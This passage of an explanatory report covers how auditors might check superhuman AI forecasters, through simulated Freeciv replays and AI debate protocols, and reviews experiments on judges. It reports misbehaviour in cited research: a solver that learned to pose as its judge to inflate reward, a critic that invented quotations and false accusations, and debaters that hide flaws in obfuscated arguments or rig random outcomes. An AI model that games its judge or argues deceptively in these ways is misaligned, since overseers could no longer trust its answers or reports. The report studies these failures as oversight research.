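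Five computer-controlled civilizations play a game until turn 60. The forecaster reads a report on their cities, treasuries, technologies and alliances, and answers questions about later turns. The researchers then continue the game 1,000 times from the same saved state, with different random numbers. If a civilization has more than 25 cities at turn 150 in 300 of the continuations, the true probability is about 30%, and a forecast of 40% is about ten percentage points too high. Auditors of real forecasts need hundreds of questions to detect an error of that size, because they see only one outcome for each question.

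Replays are especially useful for rare events. Lee and colleagues also used Micropolis, a city-building simulation, from which they picked 940 events with true probabilities of at most 5%. The average probability of these events was 1.5%, but all 24 models overestimated it, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. Part of the error may come from missing information, because the replays start from the full state of the simulation, while the models are given only a report.

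The game can also separate a policy's effect from the circumstances that led to it. In a version from June 2026, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and played the copy forward. They switched a civilization's government to a republic in one test and added 500 gold to its treasury in another. The original and the copy are otherwise identical when the change is made, so there is no confounder. As a control, they asked one model a conditional question whose condition changed nothing. Its Brier score stayed almost the same (0.165 against 0.169), but rose to 0.360 when the condition was a real switch to a republic, so the conditional wording alone didn't explain the increase.

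#### From the game to the world

Freeciv is much simpler than an economy, so a good score there doesn't show that a system can forecast the effects of a tax cut. Alexander argues only that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts might be similar in the game and the real world, even if the real world is harder to forecast.

Suppose a system's average squared error against the true probabilities is 0.02 on ordinary questions in the game and 0.05 on causal ones, and auditors estimate an error of 0.03 on ordinary questions in the real world. Its error on real causal questions would be 0.06 if the difference carries over, or 0.075 if the ratio does. Alexander argues that there is no obvious reason to expect a different gap in the real world. That makes the method good enough for preliminary evidence, but it gives auditors no way to choose between the two figures.

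Scores in the simulations agree with some real-world results. Across the three simulations that Lee and colleagues used, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with Metaculus's leaderboard and 0.86 with the leaderboard of Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench's. Much of this agreement may come from the models' general ability, because none of the three correlations differed clearly from zero after the team allowed for it. The leaderboards also measure ordinary forecasts, so they can't test the assumption about causal forecasts. Randomised trials of real policies could test it if auditors collected forecasts of the results beforehand.

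Skill in Freeciv may not carry over to real societies. The game's rules are fixed, and its computer players don't adapt to their opponents as people do. Language models have also probably read about the game in training. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which describes another Freeciv benchmark, warns that performance on it "does not validate policy recommendations for human societies".

A failure in the game may be more informative than a success. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses Freeciv to study what happens when wars or conquests interrupt a trend. According to Lee and colleagues, at the longest horizons about half of the treasuries in that analysis ended up below the model's 10th-percentile forecast. An auditor who finds such a fault in the game has a reason to look for it in real forecasts. The institute did this and found that models underestimated growth in both Freeciv and historical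 measles data.

### What each check can refute

| Check | What a failure shows | What can be wrong even after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | At least one of the forecasts is wrong | All of them, if they fit together |
| Agreement with others | The forecaster or the reference group is wrong | Anything they both get wrong |
| Early indicators and components | Over many cases, the short-run forecasts are poor | The link between the short run and the long run |
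| Simulated worlds | The system lacks a skill in that simulation | Its use of the skill in the real world |

Only a contradiction among the forecasts the auditor cares about proves that at least one of them is wrong, and demonstrating it takes no forecasting skill. Disagreement with a reference group is the weakest reason to reject a superhuman forecaster, because the group will also disagree when the forecaster is right and the group is wrong. Early indicators and simulations provide stronger evidence than disagreement but weaker evidence than a contradiction, and they are most useful when many cases show the same fault.

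No combination of these checks can confirm that 4% is the right forecast for the pension fund. Suppose the systems forecasting 4% and 20% are both consistent, have equally good scores in Freeciv and make identical forecasts for births, deaths and investment returns until 2035. They disagree only about how likely a parliament in the 2040s is to raise contributions in time to save the fund. Events before then may not show which forecast is better, but an auditor could ask each system to defend its forecast and let the other look for flaws.

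## How debate is meant to let a weaker judge check a stronger forecaster

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having AI systems argue with each other so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues mainly wanted to use debate to train AI systems by rewarding the winner, but an auditor could also hold a debate about a single forecast.

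### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The debaters narrow the argument down to something the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to follow all of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose a system claims there are 78,500 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge can't count them all.

1. The defender states how many of the primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two numbers add up to 78,500.
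2. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The challenger points to that half.
3. The defender splits that half in two, the challenger again points to a wrong count, and so on.
4. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime and sees that the defender's claim about it is false.

The debate follows a single path through an argument with a million branches. The defender must be ready to justify every part of the claim, because one flaw is enough to lose. But the challenger must know which half is wrong at each step, so this works only if the challenger can count primes too.

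Computer scientists can say precisely how much a judge gains from debate. A judge working alone can answer only questions for which a fast method exists. If a system proposes an answer, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku. If a challenger may reply, the judge can settle claims of the form

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that for the question q, the defender has some statement x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y the challenger makes. Each further round adds another layer. Irving and colleagues show that if longer questions can have more rounds, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They include finding the best move in a game of limited length and simulating a physical process for an enormous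 number of steps.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can take unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge is a program that never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

They also found that a dishonest defender could choose the results of steps that are supposed to be random, which matters for forecasts. Suppose a pension forecast comes from a simulation in which investment returns vary randomly each year from 2027 to 2060. The defender could pick above-average returns for every year. A challenger who examined any single year would find nothing wrong, because one good year is unremarkable. But if good and bad years are equally likely, the chance of 34 good years in a row is about one in 17 billion.

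### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules to stop several kinds of cheating, such as using a vague term and later picking whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater from the moment it used the term. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

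They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the argument contains a flaw, but neither knows where it is. A simplified version of their logical example shows how a debater can construct one. To defend the false claim that a fund is safe, the debater picks an unrelated statement B that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither side can check. It then makes two assertions:

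- The fund is safe, or B is true.
- The fund is safe, or B is false.

Together they imply that the fund is safe. Since it isn't, exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether B is true. The debater can split each assertion again using another unrelated statement. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. A challenger who picks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

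A judge would probably distrust assertions as odd as these, but obfuscated arguments can look natural. To build one, the debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong, then repeats the process. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they were studying.

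The honest side can only reply that each step is probably fine but there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest challenger can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge can't easily tell the two cases apart. In some honest arguments, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure about individual steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

They also distinguish between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed to check, and knowledge from patterns in data. In their view, experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can support that confidence with a written argument a layperson could check. This is a serious problem for auditing forecasts, because much of a superhuman forecaster's accuracy may come from patterns that it can't turn into such an argument.

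### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to require the defender to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger points to a faulty step, and the judge examines only that one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side can then win with little more computing than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under their method, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. After training, they would trust the defender's answer without asking a person unless the challenger points out a flaw.

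Some steps in a debate depend on human opinions, which vary. One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender leaves out one study and claims that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the challenger disputes this, human raters read the study, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in many such percentages could add up, so the theorem limits their combined effect. If every percentage changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × δ for some constant K. The number of ratings that the judge needs grows with K². Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem shows that this number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it doesn't show that collecting so many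 ratings is practical.

The protocol also stops a defender from choosing a simulation's random outcomes. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the protocol adds the two and keeps only the fractional part. The result is random if either side's number is random, so an honest challenger who picks at random can prevent the defender from arranging 34 good years.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, however, that an argument written out in full so that people can judge it may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system can judge is short.

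### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The other response keeps the argument short but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls the two sides the prover and the estimator.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim at issue is true.
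2. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, taking into account how they depend on one another.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The two sides divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

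The prover gains points if it correctly identifies whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and loses points if it gets this wrong. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and claims that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument in that round, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

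#### The stability condition

The estimator could abuse this power by casting a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments whose conclusions aren't sensitive to small errors in the subclaims. A division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of a wrong answer on each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε.

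Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning that conclusion would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance of a wrong conclusion. If an argument instead needs all of its 20 subclaims, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 20. A 3% chance of error in each subclaim then gives up to a 60% chance of a wrong conclusion, or 46% if the errors are independent.

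#### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts, in which d is the number of levels in the argument:

- **Completeness:** An honest prover that can answer all the subclaims, and divides the claim in a ρ-stable way, has an expected score of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
- **Soundness:** For any prover, there is an estimator, needing only a limited amount of extra computing, that keeps the prover's average score to at most (share of correct answers) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η. The estimator can make the margin η smaller by using more computing.

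With ρ = 4 and two levels, an honest prover scores at least 1/64 if it always answers correctly, and at most 0.6/64 plus the margin if it is right 60% of the time. Training should therefore favour correct answers.

The difference in scores shrinks quickly as ρ grows, and training takes roughly ρ^d debates to give a useful signal. When an argument depends on every subclaim, ρ equals the number of subclaims at each level, so ρ^d is the number of steps at the bottom level of the argument. Debate then has no clear advantage over checking every step.

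An unstable argument can lose even if it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an incorrect one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, note that the protocol gives no answer in such cases, rather than a false one. That makes it safe, but not very useful if many important questions have only unstable arguments.

Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* in June 2025, but the main theorem in an early preprint contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and became co-authors. The correction changed the definition of stability to use the overall probabilities of subclaims instead of their conditional probabilities.

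In practice, the prover can offer only a few subclaims at a time, because the bound on the estimator's computing includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for 10 subclaims and a billion billion for 20. The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists, using a form of outcome indistinguishability, the standard that Dwork and colleagues proposed for auditing predictions. But it constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers, and it does not show whether training would find one.

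### Questioning a single system

Debate needs a capable opponent that argues for the truth, and an auditor may not have one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) returns to interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a single powerful system that it doesn't trust. Earlier work had shown that this fails for some computations that rely on an outside source, such as human judgment or the web. If the result depends on every answer from that source, the checker has to verify them all.

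Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. (They have another method for sources with a special algebraic structure.) The system has to prove that its result follows from the answers it reports. Suppose the result stays the same as long as no more than 10% of the answers are wrong. If the system reports a false result, more than 10% of its answers must be wrong, and 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

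Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the checker's work by resetting the AI system to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adapt its answers to what came before. They tested this on robust computations with up to 67 million calls to an image classifier, which stood in for the outside source. The checker had to verify a median of only about 76 calls. The guarantee fails if the system can leave itself notes somewhere the reset doesn't erase.

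These methods don't need an honest opponent, but an argument that fails if any one of its 20 steps is wrong isn't robust either. They could help with a forecast that combines thousands of small judgments, as long as people can tell whether each judgment is right.

### Taking a pension forecast apart

In an invented version of the pension dispute, a debate could narrow the disagreement to one estimate. Both systems give a 40% chance that by 2045 the fund will be heading for exhaustion unless parliament raises contributions. The optimistic system gives a 10% chance that parliament would then fail to act in time, so its forecast is 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. The pessimistic system puts that chance at 50%, so its forecast is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

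| Subclaim | Can a judge settle it? |
|---|---|
| The fund's reserves would cover three years of benefits | Yes, from its accounts |
| The projection uses the latest table of death rates | Yes, by comparing it with the published table |
| 40% × 10% = 4% | Yes |
| Parliaments failed to act in 2 of 20 similar cases abroad | Yes, by checking the cases |
| There is a 40% chance of danger by 2045 | Partly: the judge can check the inputs and the program, but not future births or investment returns |
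| The foreign cases are a good guide to this one | Partly: the judge can compare the countries, but may not know which differences matter |
| Older voters make parliament much more likely to fail | Not directly |

The two systems agree about the fund's finances and disagree about parliament. The optimistic system cites the base rate of 2 failures in 20 cases, or 10%. The pessimistic system replies that both failures happened in the four countries with the oldest voters, and that this country will have equally old voters by 2045. Two failures in four cases is 50%. The judge can check that both counts are right.

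The debaters could also argue over whether the age pattern is luck. If voters' age made no difference, both failures would fall among those four countries only about 3% of the time. But the pessimistic system might have looked at 30 characteristics of the countries before choosing age. If those characteristics were unrelated to one another and each picked out four countries, there is about a 62% chance that at least one would match both failures by luck. Even a judge who knew how many characteristics the system had tried would have no agreed rule for how far to move from 10% towards 50%.

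Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. They suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they were unsure whether it works in general. They also suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece of weak evidence, so that an opponent can object only if that confidence is overstated. They warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

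Human raters could supply the correct answer in the caffeine example, but they can't here. The 75% there was the share of people who would see a flaw in a study, so asking people was the right way to check it. If 30% of raters expect parliament to fail, the actual chance may be quite different. A debate that treated the raters' view as the correct answer would penalise a superhuman forecaster for being more accurate than they are. The judge can't look at the outcome either, and Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden.

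The most useful result might be a draw. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters that admit ignorance and can justify it. Either system could argue that 20 foreign cases are too few to choose between 10% and 50%. The government would then know that the risk depends mostly on what a future parliament does, and could immediately pass a law that raises contributions automatically if reserves fall.

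#### Twenty steps that all have to succeed

A judge has even less chance of checking a forecast that depends on a long chain of events. Suppose a system forecasts whether a pension reform will be in force by 2045. Twenty steps must succeed, from a coalition agreement to a court ruling, and the system gives each a 97% chance if the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Chance of each step | Chance that all 20 succeed |
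|---|---|
| 96% | 44% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 98% | 67% |

Changing every step by one percentage point moves the forecast by 10 to 13 points. An opponent could argue for 96% at every step and change the forecast from the reform probably happening to it probably not happening, without saying anything implausible about any single step. A judge would need to tell 96% from 97% to know who was right, and few people could do that for a coalition agreement. Outcomes wouldn't help much either. If 97% is right, it would take about 9,000 similar events, by the sample-size formula for track records, to distinguish a forecaster that says 97% from one that says 98%.

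Forecasts don't have to be this fragile. If a system averaged 20 separate estimates of the chance of reform, raising each by one point would raise the average by only one point. An auditor could ask the forecaster for an argument of this kind, but some events happen only if 20 conditions are all met.

### What surviving a debate would prove

If the optimistic system's 4% forecast survives the debate, the auditor knows that an opponent looked for flaws and found none that the judge could recognise. If the opponent was good at finding errors, this is valuable evidence that the data and arithmetic are sound. It doesn't show that 4% is the right probability, because the opponent may have correctly objected to how the system weighed the evidence but been unable to prove it.

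Both debaters may also have missed the same flaw. Irving and colleagues suggest using one model for both sides so that neither is stronger, but copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. A rival company's model would be more likely to notice those mistakes, but if it is weaker, it may fail to refute false claims that a copy could have refuted. An auditor can run both kinds of debate, since each could catch errors that the other misses.

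The judge may be wrong in a predictable way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate. If most people think politicians act on distant problems earlier than they really do, a debater could win by steering the dispute towards that question.

The theorem about provers and estimators is also about averages. In the theorem, correct answers earn more over many questions, so training should produce a system that usually gives them. In any one debate, the judge's scores are only imperfectly related to the truth, so a single debate about one pension fund is much weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. How weak it is depends on how often real judges side with the right debater.

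## What experiments show about judges in debates

Experiments on debate mostly use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge picks the right one. Debate has made some judges much more accurate and others less accurate, depending on who judges and what the judge can check.

### People and AI models as judges

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. In one pair, the true claim was that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false claim was that it focused on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges, who weren't experts, chose a claim before the debate and again after it.

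The experiment tested 507 people across five versions. In the main version, the number who chose the true claim rose from 38 of 92 people (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%, p = 0.028). Another group talked to a single AI adviser instructed to defend either the true claim or the false one. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain in accuracy is probably real, but it left the judges not much more accurate than chance. If all 92 judges had guessed, a result at least as far from half as 53 correct would happen about 18% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, so part of its improvement may be a return towards the average. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8.

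Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individuals who were at least 75% confident after a debate were also right more often (74%) than the sample as a whole (61%). An auditor could therefore act only on confident verdicts, but would then have no verdict in many cases.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates.

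| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of the AI judges could already answer the questions correctly from their training, so the debates had little room to improve their accuracy. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, could also answer most of them, but the debates reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. That is a bad sign for using small, trusted models to supervise large ones.

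Panels of AI judges did no better when all the judges were copies of one model. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 19% and 26%.

### Training against a weaker judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge scores a model's answers during training. The model may then learn to fool the judge instead of answering correctly, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, a solver wrote an answer and the judge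 scored it. In the debate version, a critic attacked the answer before the judge decided. The same model played both solver and critic, and the critic received whatever reward the solver didn't.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

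Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The weaker judge was easier to fool, but when the solver could reply to the critic, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no reply. The stronger judge gained nothing from the reply.

The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Telling the critic to confirm correct answers made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit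 the judge unless the rules restrain them.

Researchers trained a critic with access to the true answers. It soon learned to recognise wrong solutions, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. An opponent that finds the flaw in a pension forecast might also have trouble convincing a judge.

### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, there was no critic.

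The judge's score was macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for each class is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right and the share of the class's members that the judge finds. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it finds none of the incorrect ones.

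The last two columns of the table show how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of summarising what others said.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
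| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking solutions itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it could quote the critic. These two differences always occurred together, and five pairings are too few to show which one matters. Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. A single critique was as good as a full exchange.

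This critic was free to agree, so the experiment provides little evidence about a critic that is determined to win. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post by the same team, called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the team accepted that it wasn't adversarial. The team also had to abandon several sets of problems because the answer keys were unreliable. If answer keys are unreliable even for programming problems, a test of debate on policy questions will be much harder to build.

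Earlier results fit the idea that critics help when they give the judge something to check. In the best-known success, a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues summarised in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the debaters had read a short story that the judges hadn't. Human judges answered questions about the story with 88% accuracy after a debate and 60% without one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters to win raised judge accuracy by four percentage points.

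### Forecasters who read each other's reasons

The experiments closest to a debate about forecasts have no judge. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three AI models forecast 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Each model then read the group's forecasts and reasons and revised its own. The group's forecast was the median. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. The models in a group received either the same background information or different pieces of it.

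The scores are log losses. A forecaster's log loss on a question is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before reading | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
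| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Letting models read each other's reasons clearly improved accuracy only when the models were different and had the same information. The gain was small, comparable to assigning a probability of 61.8% instead of 60.6% to the actual outcome. Schneider and Schramm didn't correct for having run four tests, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The background information was nearly useless, so the experiment couldn't show whether models benefit from pooling what they know.

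In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini up to 20 documents on each of 250 Polymarket questions. When all three copies read every document and exchanged forecasts and arguments, their disagreement shrank by about three quarters in one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Their Brier score was 0.182. Always answering 23.2%, the share of the questions that resolved as yes, would have scored slightly better, at 0.178, though nobody could have known that share beforehand.

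In the team's own design, every copy received the same half of the documents and a separate part of the rest. The copies then exchanged arguments and the documents behind them, but not probabilities. This lowered the score to 0.165 on the Polymarket questions and from 0.243 to 0.221 on a second set of 231 questions. Most of the improvement came before the copies exchanged anything, since a single round without discussion scored 0.170 on the Polymarket questions. Giving every copy all the documents while hiding the probabilities worked equally well on the Polymarket questions but hardly helped on the others.

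These results are a reason not to let two copies of one model debate a forecast from the same file of evidence. The copies would probably agree too soon, and the judge would mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Li and colleagues also tested the design by Alur and colleagues in which a supervisor agent reconciles several forecasts. This design did worse than the plain exchange of arguments on both sets of questions. The supervisor is the closest thing to a judge in this work, but it was the same model as the forecasters, not a weaker one, and it produced a combined forecast instead of deciding who was right.

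### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have asked a weaker judge to rule on debated forecasts and then scored the rulings against what happened. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a related experiment in which an AI judge graded the reasoning behind AI forecasts on a five-point scale. Its grades for 170 events differed from people's by only 0.42 points on average. This shows that people and the AI judge like the same arguments, but not whether those arguments lead to accurate forecasts.

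The missing experiment could work like this:

1. Two strong systems from different companies forecast the same open questions, and researchers keep the questions on which they differ by at least ten percentage points.
2. Weaker judges, both people and small models, give their own forecasts under four conditions: alone, after seeing the two numbers, after talking to one of the systems, and after a debate.
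3. In some debates, researchers plant a false figure in one side's documents, or make one side defend a forecast that isn't its own.
4. Once the outcomes are known, researchers score every forecast.

The judges would have to beat a simple average of the two systems' forecasts. Suppose one system forecasts 60%, the other forecasts 70%, and one of them is exactly right. Picking the wrong one adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected Brier score, while averaging always adds 0.05², or 0.0025. A judge who picks one side therefore has to be right more than 75% of the time to do better than averaging, whatever the gap between the forecasts. Human judges in Carro's main experiment were right 58% of the time. If such a judge picked the 70% forecast, the best use of that verdict would be to move the average from 65% to 65.8%.

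Measuring the judges by outcomes would also be slow. If debate helped them pick the right forecast 60% of the time instead of 50%, the expected Brier score would improve by only 0.001, which would take about 36,000 questions to detect. Researchers could instead hold debates about games of Freeciv, where replays reveal the true probability. They could then score each ruling as right or wrong, and about 200 debates would be enough, though the result might not carry over to real policy questions.

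### Persuaders against persuaders

A judge may side with the better persuader instead of the better forecaster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved listeners 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved listeners 4.6 points more. None of 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

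The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and listeners who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05). The effect on opinions mostly faded within ten months, but a judge rules right after the debate, before the effect has time to fade.

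Policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so this doesn't show that AI can talk people into a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested that with questions about physics, probability and logic. People discussed five questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they didn't, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Someone judging forecasts about 2060 wouldn't be told the correct answers either.

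Defenders of debate can reply that these listeners heard only one side, whereas a debate sets one persuader against another. Some evidence supports them. Carro's judges improved after a debate but not after talking to a single adviser, and Kenton's solver stopped posing as the judge when it faced a critic.

Two equally skilled persuaders would at best cancel each other out, so a debate helps the judge only if the truth is easier to defend. The size of that advantage varies greatly between experiments. Khan's judges were right 88% of the time, or odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the truth, while Carro's human judges were right 58% of the time, or about 1.4 to 1. If the dishonest side were persuasive enough to cut those odds by a third, Khan's judges would still be right 83% of the time, but Carro's would be right only 48% of the time.

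Studies with only one persuader also suggest that the truth has only a modest advantage. Jones and colleagues found an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their answers. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI was on average no better at talking people out of conspiracy theories than into them, although very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theories.

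The correct side did best where the judge could check something, such as a solution to a puzzle. In the pension dispute, that favours the honest side on the fund's accounts and the table of death rates. The judge cannot directly check how much weight to put on older voters, so the more persuasive system could win that point. Limiting the length of arguments should help, since it removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters and stopped Kenton's critic from winning by volume. However, a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.
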